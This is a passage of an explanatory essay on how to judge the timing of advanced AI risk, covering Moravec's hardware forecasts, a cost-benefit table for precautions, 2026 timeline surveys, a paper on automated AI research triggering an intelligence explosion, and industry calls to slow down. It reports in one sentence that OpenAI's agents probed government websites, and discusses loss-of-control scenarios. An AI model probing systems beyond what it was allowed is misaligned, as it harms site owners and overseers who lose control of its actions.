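In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec offered a way to estimate the timing by comparing the falling price of computing with the power of animal and human brains. On his projections, as Branwen reports them, computers costing about $1,000 would reach the level of lizards and mice in the 2010s and of people in the 2020s. Moravec believed that AI research had stalled for 30 of its first 50 years because its machines were too weak. A forecaster using his method would have expected to wait decades in 1960 but not in 2020.

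Branwen thinks events have proved Moravec right, because the current boom in neural networks began in 2012 with a program that a graduate student trained on two $500 graphics cards. Moravec's forecast covers only hardware, but what it implies depends on the year, which isn't true of headroom alone.

The usual argument for calm has the same flaw as the argument from headroom. Many researchers have said that AGI must be decades away because nobody knows how to build it. Engineers could have said this about aircraft in 1850, decades before the first powered flight, and Wilbur Wright said much the same in 1901, two years before it. A claim that the danger is near or far needs evidence that would have looked different in another decade, such as the size of training budgets or the length of tasks that models can complete.

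### What false alarms and delays cost

People are right to leave a building when a fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false, because leaving costs a few minutes and staying could cost their lives. The probability that justifies acting therefore depends on the price of the action. A precaution is worth its cost if:

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

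Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that someone gives it a 5% chance. The other numbers here are also invented, to show how the calculation works:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Expected benefit | Worth its cost if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspectors in AI companies | 1 | 10% | 5 | 1% |
| A long halt to AI development | 100 | 50% | 25 | 20% |

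At 5%, the inspectors are worth five times their cost, but the halt is worth only a quarter of its cost. Someone can therefore be alarmed enough to want inspectors but not a halt.

This result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 units, the halt is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. Someone who treats human extinction as an almost unlimited loss can use a tiny probability of it to justify nearly anything, reasoning that critics compare to Pascal's wager. The calculation also becomes unreliable for drastic measures, because they can create new dangers. For example, if only the careful companies stopped, less careful ones would take the lead.

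A false alarm can do indirect harm by delaying useful medicines, leading governments to pass hasty bans, and making people less likely to believe the next warning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that an attack on an AI company's chief executive, which people in AI safety condemned, may have been a foreseeable result of raising alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

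Waiting for clear evidence can leave too little time to prepare, because some precautions take years. If it takes three years to train inspectors and give them legal powers, and clear evidence will come only one year before the danger, the work has to start two years before the evidence is clear. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due in thirty years, people would start planning today. The choice is much easier in that example than it is with AI, because everyone knows the aliens are coming.

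When a danger is uncertain, policy can aim to keep options open. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a paper by RAND, an American research organisation, on how the United States should prepare for superintelligence. RAND recommends spending money now to preserve the country's options, because so much about the next stage of AI is unknown. Inspectors fit this approach well because they also gather evidence about whether more drastic measures are needed.

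Yudkowsky suggests a test for whether people are hesitating over a policy because of the odds or because of embarrassment. They imagine that everyone agrees on the chance of AGI arriving within a certain time, and agrees that the policy is the right response. If they would then support the policy without hesitation, their doubts were not about the probability.

### Forecasts and calls to slow down

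Informed people still disagree widely about the timing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies heavily on extrapolation. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. If horizons kept doubling at that rate from 16 hours, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years.

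*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, gives much later dates. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, is 2047. These dates are the respondents' judgements and don't come from extending a single curve.

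Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system that could complete year-long software projects might still fall well short. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

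*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, extrapolates from observations. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

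The paper's reason for alarm is what might happen if AI could do all of this work. Because AI systems can be copied, a field with a few thousand leading researchers could gain the equivalent of millions more. The copies could build better systems, which would speed up the research further.

According to a Chinese news report by Dong Jing, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the calculation depends on the returns to research effort, called r. This is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles once. Each round of improvement leads to a bigger one if r is greater than 1 and a smaller one if r is less than 1. The paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

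The weakest assumption is full automation. The jump from 1% to 26% doesn't show how hard the last few per cent will be, and the figures are Anthropic's own. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists three things that the researchers themselves say could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research.

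One proposal is for governments to place auditors inside leading AI companies, require those companies to report how much of their research AI does, and prepare emergency plans. These measures would be worth having even if an intelligence explosion were fairly unlikely. The same proposal includes limits on how quickly AI's abilities may grow, which would have much greater downsides than the other measures if the explosion never came.

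The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the most extreme scenario, in which the rate of progress becomes infinite at a definite date. He shows that this can happen only if the time AI takes to build its successor falls rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fit into one year. If every generation takes at least three months, no more than four fit. Ord's argument is a reason to doubt the extreme scenario, but progress could still be faster than exponential, so the argument doesn't show that alarm is unreasonable.

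Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Because he used to be more optimistic, his warning is better evidence than one from someone who has always expected disaster. His quoted statement doesn't show whether trends or recent incidents changed his mind.

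Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI's self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is an observation, but it is alarming mainly because of where it might lead. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which is the least demanding of the three measures and the only one a company can carry out alone.

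The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI was responding to what the agents had already done, so the pause would have made sense even to someone who distrusts all scaling curves.

People reject a general slowdown for several reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to limit the harm even if AI keeps improving. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. One company's delay doesn't show that every company would do the same. President Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI, reported by the Associated Press, is a political commitment rather than a forecast.

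Grace was right that concern could grow without a single decisive event. By September 2026, the head of a leading AI company had publicly asked for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him, according to the news agency ANI. Yudkowsky was also right that prominent people would still disagree about whether it was time to act.
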